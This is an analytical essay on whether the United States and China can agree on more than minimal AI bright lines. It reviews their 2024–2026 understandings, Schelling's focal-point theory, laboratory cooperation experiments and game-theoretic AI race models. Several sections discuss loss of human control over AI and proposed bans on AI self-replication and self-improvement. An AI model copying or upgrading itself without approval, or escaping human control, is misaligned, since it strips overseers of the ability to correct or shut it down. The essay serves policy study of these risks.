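# Minimal bright lines as the most that rival AI powers can agree on

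## The claim and what the United States and China have agreed so far

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each treats the technology as a race it must not lose. Their governments have also discussed limits on AI since 2024. Some people think such rivals can agree on only a few simple prohibitions, called bright lines, such as a rule that a human and not a machine decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Supporters and critics disagree about whether rivals could agree on more, whether bright lines do any good, and whether they help or hinder wider agreements. The dispute has become practical because American and Chinese leaders reached several small understandings about AI between November 2024 and November 2026.

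A bright line is a prohibition simple enough that both sides can tell what it forbids without judging matters of degree. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a bright line, but a duty to drive with reasonable care is not, because two honest people can disagree about whether a driver met it.

One kind of bright line for AI forbids a particular use. The standard example is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The AI system itself stays legal, and an army may still use it for nearly everything else.

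Another kind of bright line forbids a behaviour, regardless of who owns the system or why they want it. The best-known example is self-replication. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a list of prohibitions, the first of which is that no AI system should be able to copy or upgrade itself without people's express approval and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying. A company could still use one model to help build the next, as long as its staff approve the work and take part in it.

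A bright line can also forbid anyone from building a system in the first place. The usual proposal is to ban training above a set scale, which regulators measure in arithmetic operations. Existing thresholds of this kind trigger duties rather than bans. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The Beijing scientists asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, but did not ask for a ban on scale.

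"Red line", the more common phrase in this debate, is broader than "bright line". IDAIS listed five red lines, and several of them require judgments of degree, which a bright line avoids. One forbids an AI system to increase its power "unduly". Another forbids systems that "substantially" help people design weapons of mass destruction. Two governments could sign both and still disagree for years about what those terms prohibit.

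### Three claims that often travel together

The case for bright lines tends to combine three claims: that rivals who distrust each other can agree on bright lines and on nothing more demanding, that such lines are worth having, and that a narrow agreement will lead to a broader one.

Someone can hold one of these claims without the others. A critic can grant that bright lines are all that rivals will accept but argue that a pledge both sides find painless is worth very little. A campaigner can think the lines are valuable and see no reason to stop there. The limit and the forecast are also in tension, because if narrow agreements lead to broader ones, bright lines are the most that rivals can agree on only at the start.

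No single author appears to hold all three. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, who has handled much of the talks with Beijing about AI, comes close to the first. In November 2026 he defended an understanding about human involvement in military action by saying that it had "nothing to do with competition", as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He seems to reason that competitors can agree on anything outside their competition, though he did not say that they can agree on nothing else.

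The claim about value has the most open support. Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. They say an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" is necessary, but they also want "robust enforcement mechanisms". The Beijing scientists want international audits, with access to global markets for those who pass. Neither group accepts that minimal bright lines are the most that rival powers can agree on.

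The closest recent statement to the forecast comes from Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. He read the modest results of the September 2026 summit as an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, appears to find the forecast plausible enough to worry about. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

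### Four ideas the argument depends on

The claim about limits rests on a view of how rivals behave, which game theory describes with two simple models. Suppose the United States and China can each race ahead with a dangerous kind of AI or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, because racing wins the lead if the other holds back and avoids falling behind if the other races. So both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. A promise doesn't help, because each side still gains by breaking it.

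An assurance game differs only in that each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, so it will hold back if it is confident that the other will too. The table ranks the four outcomes for one player, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
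| It holds back, the other races | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the top two payoffs changes what an agreement can do. In the assurance game, neither side wants to cheat on a partner who is holding back, but either may cheat if it doubts that the other will hold back. Public statements, regular meetings and hotlines can reduce that doubt, but they do much less against a partner who gains by cheating.

One reason the numbers might swap is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A government that expects to lose control of its own most advanced system has less to gain from building it first, and has reason to fear the same accident in the other country.

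Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. It is intrusive when it requires access to that party's sites, machines or data. Satellites can count missile silos without anyone's permission, but an inspector who wants to read the software inside a command centre has to be let in. Even a perfectly clear rule, such as a bright line, can therefore be very hard to verify.

### From Lima to Beijing

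The first and clearest agreement on record came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Reaching this statement took months of talks between American and Chinese officials. Both governments then included the nuclear commitment in their own published accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having made it.

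The Lima statement is a political declaration that isn't legally binding and includes no inspections or penalties. It doesn't define "human control", but its subject is narrow enough that it clearly rules out the central case, in which a machine decides to use nuclear weapons.

President Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 seems to have added nothing comparable. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, asked specialists to assess the visit in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They described a new Board of Trade, a new Board of Investment and a new slogan, "constructive strategic stability", but none reported an agreed text on AI.

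Two analysts at the Asia Society Policy Institute reported a change of mood. Lizzi C. Lee traced it partly to the American company Anthropic, which had given only limited access to Mythos, a model with formidable cyber capabilities. Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or a pretext for shutting China out. Then, Lee wrote, they began to worry that American firms would build such tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That gave Beijing its own reason to discuss misuse, cyber escalation and crisis communication. Paul Triolo thought the release had made both Washington and Beijing more concerned about loss of control, and he called for guardrails and crisis channels.

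### The September dialogue and incident channel

Four months later, the two governments announced something close to a crisis channel. Their negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, as China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments do not seem to have issued a joint document on AI after the visit, and each published its own summary.

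According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to come "by November 2026". They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times quoted the fact sheet's AI passage in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported a dialogue on risks and benefits, a next round in November and a communication channel for incidents.

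The American and Chinese accounts match in substance almost clause for clause, so the September agreement is the best confirmed of the Trump period. They differ on what to call the technology. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not just for machines that outdo people at everything. Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects" Trump's choice of words and "attaches importance" to it, as CNA reported in *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). That response looked more like a courtesy than the agreement the White House had reported.

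ABC News reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's readout also included a promise by the two sides to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces. The one-page readout gave few details.

The dialogue and the hotline are procedures that forbid nothing, so a state could honour both in full and still build whatever it liked. The procedures were also unfinished. Stan noted that the White House had not defined what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that nobody had explained what notice each side would give the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

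Trump played down the dialogue within hours. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and said "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, as KSL reported in *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Chinese officials were more positive and called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

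### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in New York that the meeting would "advance" the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

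Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", then added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Bessent gave the more specific account in a CNBC interview on 20 November. According to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, he described the understanding in three ways that forbid different things. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes, which, taken literally, covers a program that reroutes supply trucks. He then said that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The last two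 versions cover only what counts as "major", which is a matter of degree.

"Involved" is also a loose word. It covers both an officer who glances at a screen and presses a button and one who studies the evidence for an hour and refuses. The Lima statement set a stricter test on a much narrower subject, asking for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the two governments have extended their shared principle from nuclear weapons to military action in general, but made it much less precise. By the definition above, the Lima statement comes close to a bright line, but the Shenzhen one does not, at least until someone defines "major".

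Bessent's account is harder to confirm, because the Chinese readouts do not support it. Xinhua's English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi urging the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language report, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (2026), also includes the sentence on human control as Xi's remark. It lists only one agreement, that the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. According to the same report, Trump named super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as a field for closer cooperation, which seems at odds with his remarks in September.

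Xi's words do not mention a rule about armed force, but they are compatible with Bessent's account. They are also broader in one respect, since they cover all AI, not just military AI. However, they record only what one leader urged, not something the two leaders agreed. Beijing does not appear to have commented on Bessent's account. So far, the Shenzhen understanding rests on one party's oral report. No signed text has appeared, and as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

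### Open dates

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as due, and there seem to be no later reports of a separate session. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. The governments met their schedule if they both count that meeting, but they probably missed it if they had meant a working session of officials.

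As of 5 December, the two presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. AsiaOne expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reported, so a broad agreement on AI there would be a surprise.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement that would be operational and have means of enforcement by the end of 2026. Nothing Washington and Beijing have announced meets that standard. The Lima agreement has no means of enforcement, the September agreements prohibit nothing, and only one side has described the military rule from Shenzhen. With less than four weeks left, the two governments whose consent matters most are not close to meeting the deadline.

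## Why a simple ban is easier to agree on than a graded limit

Two governments that both want to limit AI still have to choose the same limit. The American economist Thomas Schelling had a theory of why a limit like Lima's, which covers a single decision, is easier to agree on than one like Shenzhen's, which depends on the meaning of "major". His theory is based on focal points. A focal point is the option that parties settle on because each expects the other to find it the obvious one.

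### How two sides pick the same limit

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) begins with people who want to coordinate but cannot talk. Schelling asked an informal sample of respondents how they would meet a stranger in New York if no place or time had been set. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. When he asked them to match a partner's call of heads or tails, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Neither answer was better in itself, but people expected others to say heads.

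The same reasoning applies to limits. Suppose two governments, without consulting, each choose a limit on some dangerous kind of AI from a list of ten that look equally sensible. They have a one in ten chance of choosing the same one. Now suppose one option stands out, so that each government picks it with probability 0.8 and spreads the other 0.2 evenly over the remaining nine. Both pick the prominent option with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and they match on one of the others with probability 0.2²/9, or about 0.004, so they agree about 64% of the time. But a government that thinks the other leans even slightly towards the prominent option has the best chance of a match if it always picks that option, and if both reason this way they match every time.

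Rivals want to settle on the same limit, but each would prefer the one that suits it better. Schelling tested this kind of conflict too. He asked pairs of players to imagine they were opposing commanders and to each draw on a map the line their troops should occupy. Each wanted as much land as possible, but if their lines overlapped or left a gap, they would fight. On each side, 14 players drew their line along the river. The 15 who drew something else produced 14 different lines. A road might have served as well, but the map had several roads and only one river.

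Players often accept a focal point that puts them at a disadvantage, because they know the other side expects them to. So the obvious limit need not be fair. For example, capping training runs at the size of today's largest would be easy to describe, but it would suit whichever country was ahead.

American and Chinese officials, unlike the players, can talk to each other, but Schelling thought focal points matter in open bargaining too, because each side still needs a place to stop conceding. A negotiator who retreats from demanding 60% to demanding 50% can plausibly refuse to go further, while one who retreats to 49% looks as if he will keep sliding. If he stops at a position that differs only slightly from its neighbours, he has no answer to the question "If not here, where?"

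This makes simple bans easier to negotiate, but graded limits are still possible. Washington and Moscow negotiated numerical ceilings on missiles and warheads. Schelling himself acknowledged in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that negotiators with ample time and lawyers could have put a line across Korea almost anywhere (Isegoria's 2026 blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces long passages of the book). A simple ban therefore has the greatest advantage when the parties have little time or barely communicate.

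### Gas and nuclear weapons

Schelling's favourite case was poison gas in the Second World War. The belligerents could have adopted a partial rule, such as gas only against soldiers, gas only in defence, or no gas without warning, and some of these might have been fairer or more sensible than a total ban. But "no gas" was the only rule that each side could expect the other to arrive at. Any partial rule would have raised questions of how much, where and when, and an army that guessed wrong about its enemy's rule might have ended up with no rule at all.

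Focal points explain which rule the armies chose better than they explain why the armies kept it. Most of the European powers had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, but Schelling thought that only the threat of retaliation in kind could enforce it. Japan's conduct supports him, because its army used gas in China against forces that had little means to retaliate. His statement that nobody used gas is therefore true of the fighting in Europe but not of the whole war.

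Nuclear weapons are a better test of the focal point itself. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) pointed out that the targets in the cases he discussed had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan, although it was losing. Fear of nuclear retaliation by the target cannot explain these decisions, though in Korea the nuclear-armed Soviet Union backed America's enemies.

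The size of the explosion can't explain why nuclear weapons are treated differently from other weapons. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. A rule based on destructive power would have permitted these small weapons, as some military planners wanted. The distinction that survived was between nuclear weapons and all others. Schelling traced it to convention, with everyone expecting everyone else to treat nuclear weapons as different.

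He also used this to explain why a line is hard to redraw after someone crosses it. The line holds because each side expects the other to respect it, and a single breach destroys that expectation. The parties must then find a new stopping place, probably in the middle of a war, and there is no obvious candidate, since it is hard to say why ten nuclear weapons are acceptable but eleven are not. By contrast, each year of restraint makes the next breach a bigger step. When President Lyndon Johnson called nuclear use "a political decision of the highest order" in 1964, he cited the nineteen years that had passed without it.

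This part of the theory is less certain. Schelling conceded in his lecture that nobody knows whether a second use of nuclear weapons would have made them ordinary or renewed the horror of Hiroshima and strengthened the taboo. Gas is a partial counterexample, because the European armies used it on a huge scale in the First World War but refrained from using it against each other in the Second. A broken line can therefore be restored, although in that case it took the end of a war and a new treaty.

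### How states get round a line

The nuclear taboo had powerful opponents. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, called the distinction between nuclear and other weapons false and told colleagues in 1953 that they must somehow remove the taboo. That autumn, the administration declared in a policy document that nuclear weapons were to be as available as other munitions. This changed little, because others still expected the United States to follow the convention.

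A state that dislikes a line can weaken it when little is at stake, so that the line no longer constrains it later. In 1954 American officials discussed atomic strikes to save a besieged French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. According to the historian McGeorge Bundy, whom Schelling cites, Dulles was interested partly because such strikes could help make nuclear weapons acceptable. Defenders of the nuclear taboo seem to have understood that it could be weakened in this way. They opposed even peaceful nuclear explosions to dig harbours, and in the 1970s American arms controllers dismissed a plan to generate clean electricity from tiny thermonuclear bombs in caverns.

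More often a state leaves the line in place and seeks gains just short of it. In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman found that states exploit lines that are arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. A small step over an arbitrary line looks harmless. A state can deny having crossed an imprecise line, and it can get what it wants by a route that an incomplete line doesn't cover.

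The air war in Korea shows how far a state can go without formally breaking a rule. American pilots did not bomb airfields inside China, on the understanding that enemy bombers flew from North Korea. Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria therefore touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. This defeated much of the rule's purpose while formally respecting it, but both sides had reason to keep up the pretence because the alternative was a wider war.

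A well-chosen simple ban is precise and not arbitrary. But simplicity doesn't make a ban easier to verify, and it often makes it less complete, because the prohibitions that are easiest to state are narrow and leave much related activity permitted.

### What groups did in the laboratory

Economists have tested a related idea in experiments about climate change. Players must jointly pay enough to avoid a catastrophe, and the experimenters vary how much the players know about the threshold where the danger begins. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that groups cooperated just as well when they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold lay.

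Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much uncertainty it takes to undermine cooperation. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, every member lost €15. In one version, the students knew that their group needed 150 chips. In the others, a computer drew the required number at random from a range centred on 150 after the students had chosen. Before choosing, they could announce non-binding proposals and pledges.

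Game theory predicts that cooperation will break down abruptly once the range passes a certain width. A €1 chip returns €0.05 to its buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. Suppose the rest of the group is buying enough chips to make safety possible. If the range is *w* chips wide, each extra chip within it cuts the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*, which is worth €15/*w* to the buyer. That covers the cost only if *w* is no greater than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. A selfish player will therefore help to reach safety if the others do and the range is narrower than that, but does better by leaving it to them if the range is wider.

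| Chips needed | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version still gave themselves at least a 30% chance of escape. The students kept their pledges when they had a selfish reason to and increasingly broke them when they did not.

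Other experiments had similar results. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that uncertainty generally did harm. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better information can help a group that starts out uncertain. In their experiment, 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds, with a threshold that was either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that the range had narrowed. Cooperation revived, though not reliably, when the new range was $108 to $132, but not when it was $84 to $156.

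These results support precise targets rather than bright lines as such. The uncertainty was about where the danger began, not what an agreement meant. The groups that did best were aiming for 150 chips, a numerical target far from a total ban, and its precision helped them. If scientists could show that AI becomes uncontrollable at a particular scale of training, a numerical cap might work as well as a prohibition, but nobody can show that at present.

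Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels came closer to testing simplicity itself in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021). Subjects with different stakes negotiated payments to a common good. They cooperated more when negotiating a single commitment that applied equally to everyone than when negotiating separate pledges or a complex formula fitted to each party's situation. This result also favours simple terms, but the simple term was again a shared level of effort, not a ban.

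Researchers can use student groups to show that a change in incentives changes behaviour when nearly everything else stays the same, which is almost never possible with historical cases. The results don't measure how much the same change would affect states. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment played once, anonymously, for tens of euros. None of them gained from another's loss, whereas the United States and China both care who is ahead. The computer also counted every chip, so nobody could cheat in secret.

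### Which AI lines stand out

Human control over nuclear use is the most natural focal point among the proposals for AI. It uses the distinction everyone already recognises between nuclear and other weapons, and adds one between a person and a machine. It also has a precedent, because Biden and Xi affirmed it in Lima in 2024. How the principle applies to the steps before the decision is less clear. If a president has six minutes to act on a warning from one AI system, and chooses from options ranked by another, he still makes the decision, but it is hard to say how much control he has over it.

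Self-replication is harder to define than it first appears. A copy of a system either exists or does not, but companies routinely run many copies of the same model, so the Beijing scientists' ban depends on whether a human approved the copying. Governments would have to agree on who may give approval and whether one approval can cover a thousand copies. The ban also covers the ability to copy, which is harder to define than the act because ability comes in degrees, and a model may succeed in one test environment and fail in another.

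Agreeing on a limit for self-improvement is even harder. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a December 2025 meeting in London, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines. Participants noted that developers already use AI to train and improve AI, and that the process is continuous, so any chosen limit will be contentious. In Schelling's terms, rivals can no longer settle on "none" and have to argue about how much "some" should allow. Participants also discussed a clearer alternative, a ban on systems that update their own internal parameters as they run. Whether a system does this is closer to a yes-or-no question, but the ban would leave most AI-assisted research untouched.

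Limits on computing power have the opposite problem. They are precise and outsiders can understand them, but the scale has no natural break. Round numbers help a little. When Schelling asked 41 people to name the same sum of money, all but three chose a power of ten, but only 12 chose the most popular answer, a million dollars. Regulators have also chosen different powers of ten. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. Any number will also become outdated because, as the London participants warned, better algorithms may produce dangerous capabilities with much less computing power.

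### Can negotiators create a threshold where none exists?

Soon after the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* launched, a critic raised this objection in an online exchange, arguing that almost none of the call's examples has a clear trigger. Models keep improving on tests of self-replication, for instance, without reaching a point that everyone would recognise as the threshold. The critic then made up some bad red lines, including a ban on AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population, and said they would have fitted the list equally well. In the critic's view, the campaign was asking for a particular set of regulations, and calling them "red lines" hid how much its supporters might disagree about them.

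Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaign's organisers, accepted that red lines on the behaviour of AI have a grey area, but he denied that this makes them unworkable. He argued that where no natural threshold exists, people should create one, as regulators of nuclear power and aviation do when they set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. The regulators could have chosen a figure ten times higher or lower, he said, but what matters is that they chose one. He suggested that a treaty could state the prohibition in general terms and leave a technical body to define it and update the definition.

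Segerie also gave examples that he considered precise enough to use, including one from OpenAI. One of its tests for dangerous self-improvement was whether a model could produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. Anthropic's test for a similar danger was whether effective training compute grew as much in a single year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Two companies in the same country, worried about much the same thing, wrote different rules, as Schelling would have predicted. They were not trying to match, and they probably could if they negotiated.

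Segerie is right that an arbitrary number can work, as the students who aimed at 150 chips showed. His examples from industry are less helpful, because a regulator sets those numbers and can ground an airline that ignores them. No regulator has that power over the United States and China. If one of them went slightly over an arbitrary limit, the other would have to decide whether a small excess was worth a confrontation, and each would know that the other might let it pass.

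But arbitrary lines can gain authority through use. The 38th parallel, which divided Korea before the war, follows no river or mountain range, yet Schelling considered it one of the conflict's strongest focal points because it was on everybody's map. A computing limit that both governments wrote into law and cited for years might gain the same authority. A ban on machines deciding to launch nuclear weapons already has much of that authority, which is a good reason to expect agreement there first.

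## How a shared fear of losing control changes the incentive to race

Rival governments will cross even the most obvious line if each gains by doing so, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A shared fear of losing control of AI could remove that gain, but only if each government thinks losing control is likely enough.

### A race in which both sides can lose

Suppose each government gets 3 points if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because, whatever its rival does, a government gets one more point by racing than by holding back.

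Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a probability *p* that people lose control of AI, which reduces each government's payoff by *L*. A government that races alone can expect 4 − *pL*, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. Racing alone is therefore worse than mutual restraint once *pL* exceeds 1. If *L* is 20, or 20 times the gain from racing alone, this happens when *p* exceeds 5%.

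| Outcome for one side (*L* = 20) | No risk | *p* = 2% | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the other holds back | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| It holds back, the other races | 0 | −0.4 | −2 |

A government that puts the risk of losing control at 10% prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, which makes the race an assurance game, but a government that puts it at 2% still races, even if it fully agrees about how terrible losing control would be.

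Fear of losing control gives a government no reason to hold back if its rival is already racing. It gets −*pL* if it holds back and 1 − *pL* if it races, so racing is better by one point however large the danger is. Each government therefore has to judge whether its rival will hold back. In this game, it should hold back if it thinks the chance of that is greater than 1/(*pL*). The more governments fear losing control, the less they have to trust each other. A government that puts the risk of an accident at 10% needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back, while one that puts it at 20% needs to be more than 25% confident.

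The answer changes if a second racer makes an accident much more likely. Suppose each racing country has an independent 10% chance of losing control. A second country that joins the race raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. It would lose 1.8 points to gain one, so it should stay out even if it doesn't trust its rival at all. But if most of the danger comes from whoever is ahead, a second racer may add very little risk.

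The fear also has to be shared. If one government puts the risk at 10% and the other at 2%, the second will race, and the first then does best by racing too. The same happens if both put it at 10% but each is convinced the other isn't worried.

This reasoning favors bright lines in one respect, because a government weighs the risk of an activity against what it gains from it. Suppose a government refuses to stop racing because it puts the total risk at 2%, and letting AI systems copy themselves without approval accounts for half of that risk but only a tenth of the advantage. The copying then adds 0.2 points of expected harm and only 0.1 points of benefit, so even this government would give it up if its rival did. However, two governments that both put the total risk at 10%, and knew they agreed, could keep to a general pause. Shared fear can therefore make a narrow ban hold, but it doesn't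 show that a narrow ban is the most rivals can agree on.

### How published models compare

The closest published model comes from RAND, an American research institute. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking on most tasks. The winner gets *A* and the loser gets *B*. If either country cuts back on safety to go faster, both lose *c*. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 1 − *x*, for an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, both mutual restraint and mutual racing are stable.

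In the formula, the temptation to race depends on both the size of the prize and how much speed improves the odds of winning. If winning is worth 10 points more than losing, but cutting corners raises the chance of winning only from 50% to 60%, a country that cuts corners gains just one point on average. Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. Restraint is then easier to sustain if careful development earns more before AGI arrives, but this matters less as AGI gets closer.

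*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and the winner takes nearly everything. A country that waits is still exposed to its rival's accident, so the harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect its decision to deploy. Tan concludes that even "warning shots", meaning disasters that fall short of ending civilisation, won't slow the race.

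The two models conflict less than they seem to, because the shared cost also cancels out in the RAND model when the rival is racing. They differ in whether governments can still influence each other's choice to race or must take it as settled. Tan's result also requires the danger to be the same whether or not a second country joins the race.

A government may race because it suspects its rival will. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. If it cares only about survival, it builds, because 10% is the smaller risk. An agreement could reverse that decision by convincing the US government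 that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%, even if it couldn't rule that out.

All these examples treat the two countries as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one country to be ahead and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under their formulas, two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty both race if they think losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If they think it is more than roughly 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, they are in an assurance game. If one country has a clear lead, it can pause more easily, but the other may then race because it sees a chance to catch up.

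Roussel and colleagues present this as a case for a moratorium, but a state that "pauses" in their model still develops superintelligence, slowly and with perfect safety, and can still win. That is much easier to accept than stopping.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Danger arises only when the most advanced system gets ahead of safety research, so the leading firm sets the level of risk and can reduce it by pausing until its rival catches up. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or hold back, and at high levels only holding back is stable. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

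Secrecy makes restraint harder. In this model, if doing safety research halves a firm's speed, a firm that can hide its progress for six months can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers the same problem for states that have made an agreement. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. Suppose also that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the rival notices quickly, a state that cheats has about a 50% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, so cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, less than keeping the agreement. If slow detection raises that 50% to 80%, cheating is worth 1.44 and the agreement fails.

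Competition at home can also undermine a government's caution. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the number of firms passes a critical point, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

### Defeat, war and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that races may be overtaken, end up in a war or lose control of AI. A race could lead to war by encouraging states to automate nuclear decisions and by making the balance of power harder to judge. A state might also attack before its rival gains a decisive lead.

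War hurts both sides, so in the simple game it affects incentives much like loss of control does. A government that saw only a 2% chance of losing control would still prefer mutual restraint if it saw a 4% chance of an equally damaging war. By contrast, the prospect of being overtaken is a reason not to start a race, but it becomes the main reason to join once a rival is racing.

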